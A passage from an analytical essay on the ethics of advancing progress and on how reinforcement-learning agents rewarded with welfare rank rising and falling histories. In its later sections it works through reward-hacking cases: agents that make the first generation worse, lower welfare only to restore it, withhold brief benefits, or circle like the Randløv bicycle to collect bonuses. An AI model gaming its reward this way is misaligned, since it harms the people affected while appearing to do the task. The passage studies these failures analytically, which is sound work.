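| Advancement, end moves too | v(t + δ) | −v(0) × δ | 1 year: −2 |
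| Speed-up, fixed end date | v(γt) | (v(T) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × T | 1 percent: +8.9 |
| Speed-up, end moves too | v(γt) | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × T | 1 percent: −14.9 |
| Gain | v(t) + b | b × T | 0.05 a year: +15 |
| Enhancement | γ × v(t) | (γ − 1) × v̄ × T | 1 percent: +15 |

The gain and the enhancement tie because 0.05 is 1 percent of the average height. That comparison doesn't depend on the length of the future, which is convenient because nobody knows that length.

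Lasting changes are harder to find than the table might suggest. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first to do so probably gave humanity an advancement rather than a speed-up. A scientific discovery is usually a temporary benefit too, because someone else would have made it later. Ord thinks the clearest gains come from saving something irreplaceable, such as a species or a work of art. Masny also wants people to conserve such things, but Ord models their loss differently. In his model, the loss of a painting is whatever it would have contributed in later years, whether people neglected it or lightning struck the museum.

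### What a year's advance replaces

We can derive the first two rows by dividing the original future into its first year, A, and the remaining 299 years, B. An advance of one year skips A and starts B immediately. If an outside event fixes the end date, there is room for an extra year, C, after B. The future changes from A + B to B + C, so people lose a year at the present level and gain one at the final level, a change of C − A. In the example, A is worth about 2 and C about 8, for a benefit of 6.

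If progress also brings the end a year closer, C never happens. The future shrinks from A + B to B, so the total falls by 2 units. The loss is easy to miss because people are better off at almost every date until the new end than they would have been. Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) compares the advance to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

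An asteroid or the death of the sun would end history at the same time even if progress came a year earlier. A nuclear war, or a slow accumulation of bureaucracy and decadence, might come sooner if progress did. A resource like Masny's Compound X might also run out sooner if people got richer sooner.

Ord suspects that economists have overlooked the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever. An endless curve can slide to the left without leaving a gap, because there is always more of it. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme, since each year's benefit comes from the following year and the debt never has to be repaid. Discounting can also hide the problem, because it can favor having the good years sooner even if there are fewer of them.

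Ord doesn't try to say which kind of ending is more likely, and concludes that all the historical evidence of rising living standards can't show whether advancing progress is good. That seems right, but being unsure about the ending doesn't leave the two sides evenly balanced. If p is the probability that the end moves with progress, the expected effect of a one-year advance in the example is

6 × (1 − p) − 2 × p = 6 − 8p

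which is positive as long as p is below 75 percent. If the final level were 200 instead of 8, the advance would be worth the gamble at any probability below 99 percent. On the other hand, a civilization that outlasts its best days and lingers until the sun burns out might end at a level of 1. Advancing progress would then be a mistake even with a fixed end date.

The result for a moving end also changes if the skipped year would have been dangerous. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself at the end of the coming year, and an advance skips both the year and the danger. People lose 2 units but avoid a 1 percent chance of losing the other 1,498, for an expected net gain of about 13 units. Ord allows that an advance could skip a danger this way. That is plausible if the danger comes from spending time at the present stage, as it might with a standing nuclear arsenal, but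 much less plausible if it comes from a discovery that people will still have to make.

Advancing only some kinds of progress could lengthen the future as well as improve it, for example if better institutions arrived before more destructive weapons. But as the Forethought essay points out, this isn't an argument for progress in general. If advancing everything would be bad and advancing some things would be good, advancing only the rest would probably be worse than advancing everything.

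### The same area under a falling curve

If value instead fell steadily from 8 to 2 over the 300 years, the area would still be 1,500. The slope of the curve has no value of its own in Ord's model, so the rising and falling futures are equally good.

The direction of history still makes a great difference to what people should do. With a fixed end date, advancing the falling future by a year would replace a year at 8 with a year at 2, a loss of 6. Delaying it by a year would add 6. Someone who only adds up value will therefore want to speed history up when things are improving and slow it down when they are getting worse, even while thinking the two histories equally good as wholes.

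The value of a permanent advance depends only on the two ends of the curve. If value rises from 2 to 8 and then falls back to 2, advancing the whole future by a year while the end date stays fixed adds no value. A temporary advance that lasts until the peak is worth 6, because people reach the peak a year early, stay there a year longer, and then decline on the original schedule.

Ord doesn't argue at length for separability across time. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) defends a similar assumption, which he calls Period Independence, and says that it excludes the kind of "shape" Velleman found in lives.

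Beckstead's main argument resembles the Egyptology objection. Beckstead imagines that world leaders have decided to build a system for deflecting asteroids. Scientists then discover that a very large population of other people with wonderful lives planted life on Earth long ago. It would be odd for the leaders to conclude from this that the system matters less.

The story is a good objection to theories on which each additional good life is worth less than the last, but not to the rule that subtracts half of every drop in welfare. The discovery may add one large drop at the beginning of human history, but that drop has happened whether or not anyone builds the system. So the discovery is irrelevant under this rule, as Beckstead thinks it is. The growing history is a harder case for the rule, because there how large the third generation should be depends on the welfare of the second, which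 is already dead.

Beckstead also replies that avoiding extinction would probably improve the shape of history, since the best times are likely to lie ahead. This may be true, but it is a forecast, and someone who expects a long decline could accept the same theory of value without concluding that avoiding extinction would improve history's shape.

### How much a vast future depends on addition

Beckstead uses Period Independence to support an argument about the size of the future. He assigns at least a 1 percent probability to humanity or its descendants surviving for a billion years, and at least a 1 percent probability to their lasting 100 trillion years if they do. Multiplying these gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years. If future centuries are about as good as this one, those years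 would add a hundred times as much value as making the present century twice as good.

A one-year advance can't easily match this, because its value doesn't grow with the length of the future. Ord estimates that if humanity could last a million years, most of them on a high plateau, advancing progress by a year would be about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in our chance of surviving near-term dangers. He thinks the improvement in our chance of survival would be much easier to achieve.

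The argument multiplies the welfare in a typical period by the number of periods, so it seems to need a theory that adds up welfare. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this with 10 billion people at welfare level 1. We can raise all of them to level 2, or leave them as they are and create new people at level 1.5. The total view favors creating the new people if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. The average view never does, because the first option raises the average to 2 and the second keeps it below 1.5.

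But as Budolfson and Spears's examples showed, people the choice doesn't affect can change which option the average view favors. Suppose there are also 10 trillion creatures at level 0, most of them long dead. Raising the 10 billion people to level 2 then gives an overall average of about 0.002, while creating 100 billion people at level 1.5 gives about 0.016, so the average view now favors creating people instead.

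Tarsney and Thomas prove that this is no accident. If the background population has an average welfare of c, adding a group of people changes the overall average by

(sum of w − c over the added people) ÷ (background population + added people)

When the background population is enormous, the denominator is almost the same whichever group we add, so the ranking depends on the numerator, which is a critical-level score with the critical level at c. Variable-value views also come to rank groups this way, and many egalitarian views come to resemble a sum that gives extra weight to the worse-off. One exception is Asheim and Zuber's view, which ranks people from worst off to best off and approaches a theory that gives absolute priority to the worse-off.

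The real background population may well be large enough for this to matter. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. If animals with shorter lives and fewer cortical neurons count for less, the figure falls to about 10 trillion, which is still a thousand times the number of people alive.

They then ask how much the present generation should sacrifice to make extinction, or a comparable catastrophe, less likely. Suppose 10 billion people are alive at welfare level 1, a future population of 100 quadrillion would live at level 2, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, and the background population is at level 0. Under the average view with no background population, each person alive should give up about two billionths of a unit of welfare for each one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk. With a background population of 10 trillion,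 this rises to four millionths. With 100 quintillion, which the number of past vertebrates on Earth alone may exceed, it rises to 0.02, or 2 percent of each person's welfare. This is almost exactly the sacrifice implied by the critical-level view.

A defender of the average view could refuse to count anyone our choices can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people who follow that policy at different times, with the same information, can bring about an outcome that both consider worse than one they could have had.

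Tarsney and Thomas describe a population by how many lives it contains at each level of lifetime welfare, so the rising and falling histories count as the same population. Their theorems therefore don't cover pattern-sensitive rules, on which the order of events matters, and their proposed extensions for future work don't include order.

Judging by the drop penalty, the answer seems to depend on whether a rule measures drops in *average* or *total* welfare. Suppose one person lives in each period of the falling history, at 8, then 5, then 2, alongside 999 unaffected people who are always at 5. If the rule uses average welfare, the average falls only from 5.003 to 4.997, and the penalty shrinks from 3 units to 0.003. With enough of these unaffected people, the rule becomes almost indistinguishable from the total view. If the rule uses total welfare, the total still falls by 6 and the penalty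 is still 3, however many unaffected people there are.

A background population that lived earlier makes even less difference to the rule. Of the periods before the choice, only the last one's level matters, so adding a trillion earlier periods changes nothing.

The argument from the size of the future can still hold without any such convergence. If no period has negative welfare, welfare can't drop by more than the level it drops from, so the drops in a history can't add up to more than its total welfare. Subtracting half of every drop therefore leaves at least half the total, even if welfare alternates between 8 and 0 forever. A penalty of more than 1 point per unit of decline would remove that guarantee. But with a penalty of half a point, a future that is a hundred million times as valuable as the present century on the total view is still worth at least about fifty million times as much.

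## An AI agent rewarded with the sum of welfare

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the software, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called a reward. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards it brings in, which Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define in the usual way with a discount factor d:

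Return = R₁ + d·R₂ + d²·R₃ + …

The aim of training is to find a policy whose expected return is as high as possible.

This formula has the same structure as the discounted sum of welfare. To build an agent that acts on the total view, a designer could set the reward in each period equal to the population's welfare in that period and leave out the discounting. No instrument measures welfare, but supposing that one exists is helpful because any remaining problem must then come from the summing, not the measurement.

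### Ties, discounting and shutdown

With d at 1, the rising and falling histories both have a return of 15, so the agent is indifferent between them. It would choose 8, 5, 2.01 over 2, 5, 8, because the return is then 15.01. People who think the original histories are equally good should accept that choice, but those who think decline is bad in itself will object unless they think it matters less than a hundredth of a unit of welfare.

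Designers usually set d below 1, partly to keep the return finite when there is no last period. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) explains discounting using a company's profits. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year because the company can invest it. That reason doesn't apply to welfare, which can't itself be invested. People can invest money and labor for later generations, but the results are already included in those generations' welfare.

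With a discount factor of 0.9, the falling history has a return of 14.12 and the rising history 12.98, so the agent prefers the falling one. It would even choose a history of 8, 5, 0.6 over the rising one, because 8, 5, 0.6 has a return of 12.986, although it contains only 13.6 units of welfare.

A constant risk of shutdown has the same effect, even if the designer sets d at 1. Suppose the agent has a 10 percent chance of being switched off after each period and receives no rewards after that. The second reward arrives with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.81, so the expected return is the sum discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period. Stern discounts for a similar reason, the chance that future people will never exist, but here the people go on living after the shutdown and only the rewards stop. The agent would favor decline because of its own risk of shutdown, which makes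 no difference to how well anyone's life goes.

When two returns tie exactly, the agent has to choose on some basis other than ethics. Hibbard writes that the AI "can flip a coin". Many programs that search a list for the largest number return the first one they find, so the order in which a programmer listed the actions could decide between progress and decline. An agent that estimates returns from experience will rarely see an exact tie. If it estimates 15.02 for the falling history and 14.97 for the rising one, it will choose decline because of an error in the second decimal place.

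### The reward hypothesis

A designer who dislikes these results might look for a better reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Researchers now call this the reward hypothesis. If it is right, some reward must express the goal of avoiding decline.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries between histories, and ask when a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can reproduce that ranking. Markov rewards are convenient because, if the environment is Markov too, some policy that depends only on the current state will be optimal, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*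 (2026) explains.

Four of their five conditions are the axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in the 1940s. Completeness means that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity rules out rankings that go in circles. Independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

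Completeness rules out rough equality, which several philosophers accept. Someone might think the rising and falling histories are only roughly equal, as Parfit thought two careers might be. An extra hundredth of a unit wouldn't then settle which history is better, but with a numerical reward it always does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises the same concern about values such as happiness and justice, which may have no common measure. It points out that a goal written as a Markov reward must obey all five axioms, whether or not the designer meant it to.

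The first four axioms guarantee that we can give every history a value V so that better lotteries have higher expected values. We can then turn any goal that satisfies these axioms into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the resulting change in the value of the history so far. Suppose the goal is to maximize total welfare minus the full size of every drop. The falling history is worth 8 after one period, 10 after two and 9 after three, so the rewards are 8, 2 and −1. But calculating rewards this way can require a complete record of the past.

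### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom removes the need for a record. Bowling and his coauthors call it temporal γ-indifference, where γ is a discount factor that may depend on what has just happened. In plain words, when the same event comes before two possible futures, it may shrink the difference in value between them, but it has to shrink all such differences by the same factor. For an event t and any futures A and B,

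V(t, then A) − V(t, then B) = γ(t) × [V(A) − V(B)]

with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

When γ is 1, we can test the axiom with two coin tosses. The first leads to either the history 8, 5 or a single period at 8. The second leads to either the history 8, 8 or a single period at 5. If we only add up welfare, each toss has an expected value of 10.5. If we also subtract the size of every drop from the sum, the first has an expected value of 9 and the second stays at 10.5, because only the first can bring a decline. The axiom requires indifference between the tosses, so it excludes a preference for the second.

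Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r for which

V(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × V(A)

This formula follows from the fifth axiom in one step. Let B be an empty future worth 0, and let V(t) be the reward for t.

With the drop rule, no choice of γ works. The histories (8, 5), (8, 8) and (8, 9) score 10, 16 and 17. The table shows how much two improvements are worth after a period at 8 and with no earlier period.

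| Change | No earlier period | After a period at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of 5 becomes 8 | +3 | +6 |
| Welfare of 8 becomes 9 | +1 | +1 |

The first row requires a factor of 2 and the second a factor of 1. Subtracting only half of every drop doesn't help, because the first row then requires a factor of 1.5.

The axiom is closely related to separability. Bowling and his coauthors show that, given the other four axioms and allowing γ to be any non-negative number, it is equivalent to memorylessness, the condition that an earlier event never changes how two futures rank. The drop rule violates this condition too, since an earlier period at 8 can reverse its ranking of "2 then 9" and "5 then 5". An agent with a memoryless goal never needs to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were, but it also ignores how well off the previous generation was, even when it is about to make the next one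 poorer.

The theorem has a loophole, because γ may vary. Suppose γ is 0.9 after a period at 8 and 1 after any other period. The rising history is then worth 15 and the falling history 8 + 0.9 × (5 + 2) = 14.3, so a Markov reward can rank the rising history higher, as a critic of decline would want. But it does so for a bad reason, which is that everyone who lives after a period at 8 counts for less, even if they are better off than the people before them. If all the later periods together were worth 100, raising the first period from 5 to 8 would add 3 units in that period and remove 10 from the later ones.

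*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to a single fixed discount factor, which closes the loophole. If r(2) and r(8) are the rewards for periods at 2 and 8, the rising history leads the falling one by

(1 − γ²) × [r(2) − r(8)]

With γ at 1, the two histories always tie. With γ below 1, the rising history scores higher only if the agent gets more reward for a period at welfare 2 than for one at welfare 8, and nobody would want to build that agent.

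Giving up continuity doesn't help either. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that the remaining axioms describe agents with several rewards in order of priority, where a second reward matters only if the first is tied. The second reward must also obey the fifth axiom, so it can't favor progress if it depends only on the current period's welfare and nothing is discounted. In that case it adds up the same three entries in a different order, and ties again.

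The problem can be slightly worse when histories never end. Bowling and his coauthors compare policies by a rule close to the overtaking criterion. An undiscounted agent that used this rule would prefer 8, 5, 2 repeated forever to 2, 5, 8 repeated forever.

### Rankings that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already shown that the reward hypothesis fails for Markov rewards if goals can be arbitrary rankings. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to an agent, Bob, through rewards alone. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of some fixed length. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

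Their main example has only two states and two actions. Suppose an agent presses a red or a blue button, then chooses again, and its task is to press each button once. Red-blue ranks above red-red only if the second press brings more reward for blue than for red, and blue-red ranks above blue-blue only if it brings more for red than for blue. No reward can meet both conditions, and changing the discount factor doesn't help. A simple task such as "always move in the same direction" has a similar problem if the agent observes only its current position.

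They also give a way to check whether a suitable reward exists. A trajectory's return is a weighted sum of unknown rewards, so each demand that one trajectory beat another is a linear inequality. A standard linear program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none. Suppose Alice demands that 2, 5, 8 beat 8, 5, 2 and that 8, 8, 8 beat 2, 2, 2. The program would find no solution, because the second demand requires more reward for an 8 than for a 2, while the first requires the opposite if later rewards are discounted and can't be met if they aren't.

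To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward, so the problem isn't confined to a few contrived examples. The result is weaker evidence about the tasks designers want to set, since people don't choose their goals at random.

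We can learn little about goals from some of the failures. In another example from Bowling and his coauthors, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state that he never reaches. They exclude such cases because the policies produce identical histories. This objection doesn't apply to the button task, where the histories differ and the fifth axiom fails.

### Putting last period's welfare into the state

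All of these results take the state as given. If the agent remembers which button it pressed first, the button task becomes easy, because the reward for the second press can depend on the first. The same repair works for decline. Let the state include last period's welfare as well as this period's, and set the reward as follows:

Reward = this period's welfare − any drop since last period

| History | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Return |
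|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Falling: 8, 5, 2 | 8 | 2 | −1 | 9 |

This reward is Markov because it depends only on the current state. It also satisfies the fifth axiom, which applies to the enlarged states. "A 5 after an 8" and "a 5 with nothing before it" are now different events with different rewards, so the axiom no longer requires that a change from 5 to 8 be worth the same in both settings.

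The agent still adds up its rewards as before. The sum can favor progress if the rewards depend on whether welfare has declined, but not if each reward is just that period's welfare. Hibbard's agent already had this flexibility, since its utility at each step could depend on the whole history up to that point.

Even if the agent loses reward for every drop in welfare, discounting can make it prefer the falling history. With a discount factor of d, the falling history's return is 8 + 2d − d², and the rising history's is 2 + 5d + 8d². The returns are equal when d is two-thirds, and the agent prefers the falling history when d is smaller.

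The repair is what Broome calls dispersion, and his objection to it applies here. In the falling history, the third generation's welfare of 2 is worth having, yet the reward for that period is −1, which would be a mistake in a theory of welfare.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and a system of rewards gets its meaning from the preferences it expresses. Two reward systems with different numbers can express the same goal, much as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. On this view, a reward of −1 doesn't imply that anyone's life is bad. The practical danger is that somebody might later read the agent's rewards as a record of how well people are doing.

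An agent can also need memory when nobody objects to decline. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that adds up several objectives with different discount factors. In one example, a day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00. Playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18, so the best plan is to play for exactly one day. But if the agent doesn't remember having played, it faces the same choice the next morning and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00.

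Pitis proves that, under a few plausible axioms, no Markov reward can combine objectives whose discount factors differ, and solves the problem by adding one number per objective to the state. In the example, the agent has to remember that its plan began yesterday. Valued from yesterday, a second day of play is worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27, so the agent works. An agent serving generations that differ in patience would need the same kind of memory.

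### What the memory costs

Suppose the environment has 1,000 states and the designer rounds welfare to ten levels. Including last period's welfare in the state can multiply the number of states by ten, to 10,000. Including the last three periods' welfare can raise the number to a million. An agent that kept the whole history would have ten times as many possible records after each period, and would almost never see the same record twice.

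How much the agent must remember depends on which facts about the past matter, not on how long the past is. A rule that penalizes falling below the highest welfare ever reached needs only one extra number, that maximum. Under Masny's account, the agent would have to keep an inventory of the valuable things each generation inherited and know whether people lost them through neglect or bad luck. Velleman's view of lives is harder still to apply, because almost any early event might turn out to give a later one its meaning.

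Many researchers specify this kind of memory with a reward machine, which has a finite set of memory states, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each move. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine keeps just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one. In the paper's example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for bringing gold to a marketplace and 1.1 for bringing platinum, if it has done everything in the right order. For the drop rule, the machine needs one memory state for each level of welfare and another for the start. Ordinary reward machines produce only fixed rewards, so the paper extends them to handle noisy rewards. Any real measure of welfare would also be noisy.

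If the agent can observe the machine's memory state, standard training methods apply again. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses this in its experiments to separate the difficulty of remembering from that of exploring.

An agent wastes trials if it relearns how the environment behaves for every memory state. Higher welfare last year may change the reward for this year's action, but it doesn't change how much water a dam holds back. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) introduces QR-Max, an algorithm that learns how the environment behaves once and reuses that knowledge for every memory state. Suppose there are 1,000 environment states, ten memory states and four actions, and the agent needs 100 trials to learn what each action does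 in each environment state. Learning every combination from scratch takes up to 4 million trials. Learning the environment and the memory separately takes up to 410,000, because the memory follows fixed rules and the agent needs to observe each change of memory state only once.

Trapasso and colleagues tested QR-Max on five maps with seven reward machines each. It needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much experience as the standard methods they compared it with. The algorithm assumes that someone has already decided what the agent should remember and that the agent can observe it. This assumption is easy to satisfy for a rule about drops in measured welfare, but much harder for a rule about neglect.

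Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. Their agent has a small memory that it updates at every step, and training adjusts both what it stores and how it acts, solely to raise the return. Earlier methods usually trained the memory to predict what the agent would observe next, which can mean storing many details that don't affect the reward. The new method did better overall than those methods on five test problems. However, Kar and colleagues guarantee only that training settles where no small adjustment would help, which may not be the best policy available.

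*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards and the state unchanged but replaces the sum with other functions of the rewards, such as the maximum, minimum or average. Without discounting, each of these gives the rising and falling histories the same score, because the order of the rewards doesn't affect it. The drop rule fits the paper's general framework if the calculation runs backward from the final period and tracks both the score and the next period's welfare. That is enough to score a given policy. To find the best policy, the agent still needs to know the previous period's welfare, because the best choice after a period at 2 can be wrong after a period at 8.

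Replacing the sum can also produce strange behavior. When Tang and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander to maximize its discounted rewards minus their variance, it stayed in the air until the mission ended. This avoided the extreme rewards that both good and bad landings bring.

Subramani and his coauthors compare 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and formulas of temporal logic. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. The most expressive options can represent any ranking of policies that the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no current technique can optimize them in general. They add that many methods for learning a reward from people's judgments assume a Markov reward, so a preference about the order of events may be lost before training begins.

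## An AI agent given a bonus for improvement

A designer who dislikes an agent that is indifferent between progress and decline could pay it for progress. From the second period on, the reward would be that period's welfare plus k times the change since the period before, so the agent would have to remember last period's welfare. Without discounting, the changes cancel as they do in a single life, and the return over three periods is

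(1 − k)w₁ + w₂ + (1 + k)w₃

With k at 0.5, the agent prefers the rising history to the falling one by 18 to 12.

A k above 1 rewards a worse beginning, as it does in a single life, but an agent can act on that incentive. At k = 1.5, the history 0, 5, 8 has a return of 25, while 2, 5, 8 has a return of 24. An agent that controls all three periods will therefore take 2 units of welfare from the first generation without giving them to anyone else. A new manager who writes off every doubtful asset in the first year to make later profits look better is doing something similar.

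### Gains alone and losses alone

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of g to the agent's return for every unit of welfare gained and subtracts nothing extra for losses. The history 8, 8, 8 has a return of 24. The history 8, 5, 8 contains only 21 units of welfare but earns a bonus of 3g for the recovery, so its return is higher when g is above 1. At g = 1.5, its return is 25.5. The agent can also repeat the drop and recovery. With the same g, 8, 0, 8, 0, 8 has a return of 48, against 40 for five periods at a steady 8.

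In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an early case of this. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains an extra 3 for every step toward the goal. One step forward and one step back then gives a net gain of 1 point, and an agent that repeats this for long enough can earn more than the 100 points it would get for reaching the goal.

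Now suppose the designer subtracts l from the agent's return for every unit of welfare lost and adds nothing extra for gains. Welfare is at 2, and the agent can raise it to 8 for one period, but it will then fall back to 2 whatever the agent does. The history 8, 2 has a return of 10 − 6l, and the history 2, 2 has a return of 4. If l is above 1, the agent will withhold the good period because it can't last. At l = 1.5, it would even refuse a treatment that raised welfare to 8 for one period and had less than a 20 percent chance of keeping it there for a second.

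| Added to welfare | What pays above the threshold | Threshold | Returns at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k for every change, up or down | Making the first period worse | k = 1 | 0, 5, 8: 25; 2, 5, 8: 24 |
| g for every gain | Lowering welfare and restoring it | g = 1 | 8, 5, 8: 25.5; 8, 8, 8: 24 |
| −l for every loss | Withholding a brief good time | l = 1 | 2, 2: 4; 8, 2: 1 |

The loss penalty may be harder to supervise than the gain bonus, because an agent that withholds a benefit only has to leave things as they are, while one that lowers welfare to restore it later has to do visible harm.

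The thresholds also depend on how long a change lasts. A two-period dip is worthwhile to the agent only if g is above 2, and the agent withholds a two-period benefit only if l is above 2. The higher threshold for gains offers little protection, because the agent can choose the shortest dip available.

Measuring welfare more often can greatly lower the thresholds. Suppose the designer keeps welfare on an annual scale but measures it monthly. A holiday that raises welfare from 2 to 8 for a month then adds only half a unit, while the drop at the end still subtracts 6l. The threshold falls from 1 to one-twelfth, so an agent with l at 0.5, which was safe on annual figures, would cancel the holiday.

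### When a bonus changes nothing

Designers often add rewards for progress without wanting to change the agent's goal. An agent that gets a reward only when it finishes a long task may take a very long time to learn anything, so they give it hints along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer assigns every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and adds the following to the reward for each move:

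d × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here d is the agent's discount factor. Adding this bonus does not change which policies are best. Ng and his coauthors also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other bonus for moving between states preserves the best policies in every environment.

The proof uses the same cancellation as before. Over T steps, the additions come to

d^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

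The agent can't change the first state, and the other term shrinks to zero if the history never ends and the potentials are bounded. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, individual steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its return by looping. The bicycle stops circling if it loses 3 points for each step away from the goal, the same number it gains for each step toward it.

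When a task does end, the potential of the last state matters. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent can end the task in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of 0, the agent gets 1,000d for the first and 100 + 10d for the second, so it wrongly chooses the first whenever d is above about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the task ends. Any bonuses the agent has collected for reaching a high potential are then deducted at the end.

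The improvement bonus is a case of shaping in which the potential is k times current welfare. Suppose that k is 0.5, nothing is discounted, and welfare was 5 before the agent took over. The agent also gets a bonus or charge for the change from 5 to the first period's level. If the designer follows Grześ's rule, the agent makes a final payment of half of the last period's welfare:

| History | Total welfare | Bonus over three periods | Final payment | Return |
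|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: 2, 5, 8 | 15 | +1.5 | −4 | 12.5 |
| Falling: 8, 5, 2 | 15 | −1.5 | −1 | 12.5 |

The histories tie again. Shaping is safe for an ordinary task because it doesn't change which policy is best. That makes it useless to someone who thinks progress is valuable in itself and wants the bonus to change the best policy. The linear bonus favors the rising history only if the agent keeps its earned bonus at the end.

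In an endless history with discounting, there is no end at which to keep it. Let S be the discounted sum of welfare and w₀ the level before the agent starts. If the designer adds k times each change in welfare, the return works out as

(1 + k(1 − d)) × S − k × w₀

The agent can't affect w₀, so it ranks policies by S, as it did without the bonus. With d at 0.9 and k at 0.5, the bonus multiplies every return by 1.05 and subtracts a constant. The agent still prefers 8, 5, 2 to 2, 5, 8 if the same future follows both. A penalty for losses alone doesn't cancel in this way and can change what the agent does.

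### Rewarding pleasant surprises

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that chooses its own goals by looking for results that are better than it expects. At every step the agent compares what it gets with its estimate of how well things will go:

Prediction error = reward + d × estimated value of next state − estimated value of current state

The agent tries to maximize the expected discounted sum of these errors. An agent that maximized ordinary value might choose the nearest goal repeatedly. Gershman's agent stops pursuing a goal once it has learned to reach it, because reaching it is no longer surprising, and moves on to something it hasn't mastered.

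Gershman thinks the proposal also explains a well-known finding in psychology. People usually prefer payments that increase over time, in some experiments even when the total is lower, and they prefer discomfort that decreases to discomfort that increases. As an agent approaches a goal, its prediction errors roughly track how fast its estimate of its prospects rises. Gershman infers that an agent maximizing these errors will prefer rewards that increase over time.

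The inference doesn't hold for a simple choice between two sequences. A prediction error is a reward plus a shaping term, with the agent's estimate as the potential. The estimates therefore cancel, and Gershman derives the result:

Expected sum of errors = true value − estimated value at the start

The derivation assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or nearly so, while the agent adds up the errors. Under that assumption, as Gershman says, pursuing a given goal is equivalent to maximizing ordinary value. But an agent that ranks sequences by ordinary value doesn't favor a sequence because it rises. For example, an agent might be able to receive either 2, 5, 8 or 8, 5, 2 from the same starting point, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an estimate of 10. The errors sum to 2.98 for the rising sequence and 4.12 for the falling one, so the agent chooses the falling one.

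The agent does favor a kind of improvement when it chooses between *goals*, because its estimates for them can differ. Suppose one goal is worth 10 and the agent expects 10, while another is worth 6 and the agent expects 2. The expected surprise is 0 for the first and 4 for the second, so the agent picks the less valuable goal. Gershman also describes a mixed version that gives some weight to ordinary value. In this example, the agent picks the more valuable goal once that weight is above one half. The agent doesn't prefer histories that get better in either version. Rewarding surprise also shares a drawback with the linear bonus, because a lower starting estimate raises the expected sum of errors, just as lowering the first period's welfare can raise the return when k is above 1.

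Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents with a related reward. It combines the task reward, its difference from what the agent expected from its action, and its difference from a fixed aspiration. These agents learned faster than agents with only the task reward and did better in a wide range of environments, but they were less happy, if happiness means the combined reward. They did badly when the aspiration was too high, and remained dissatisfied when they had many similar options.

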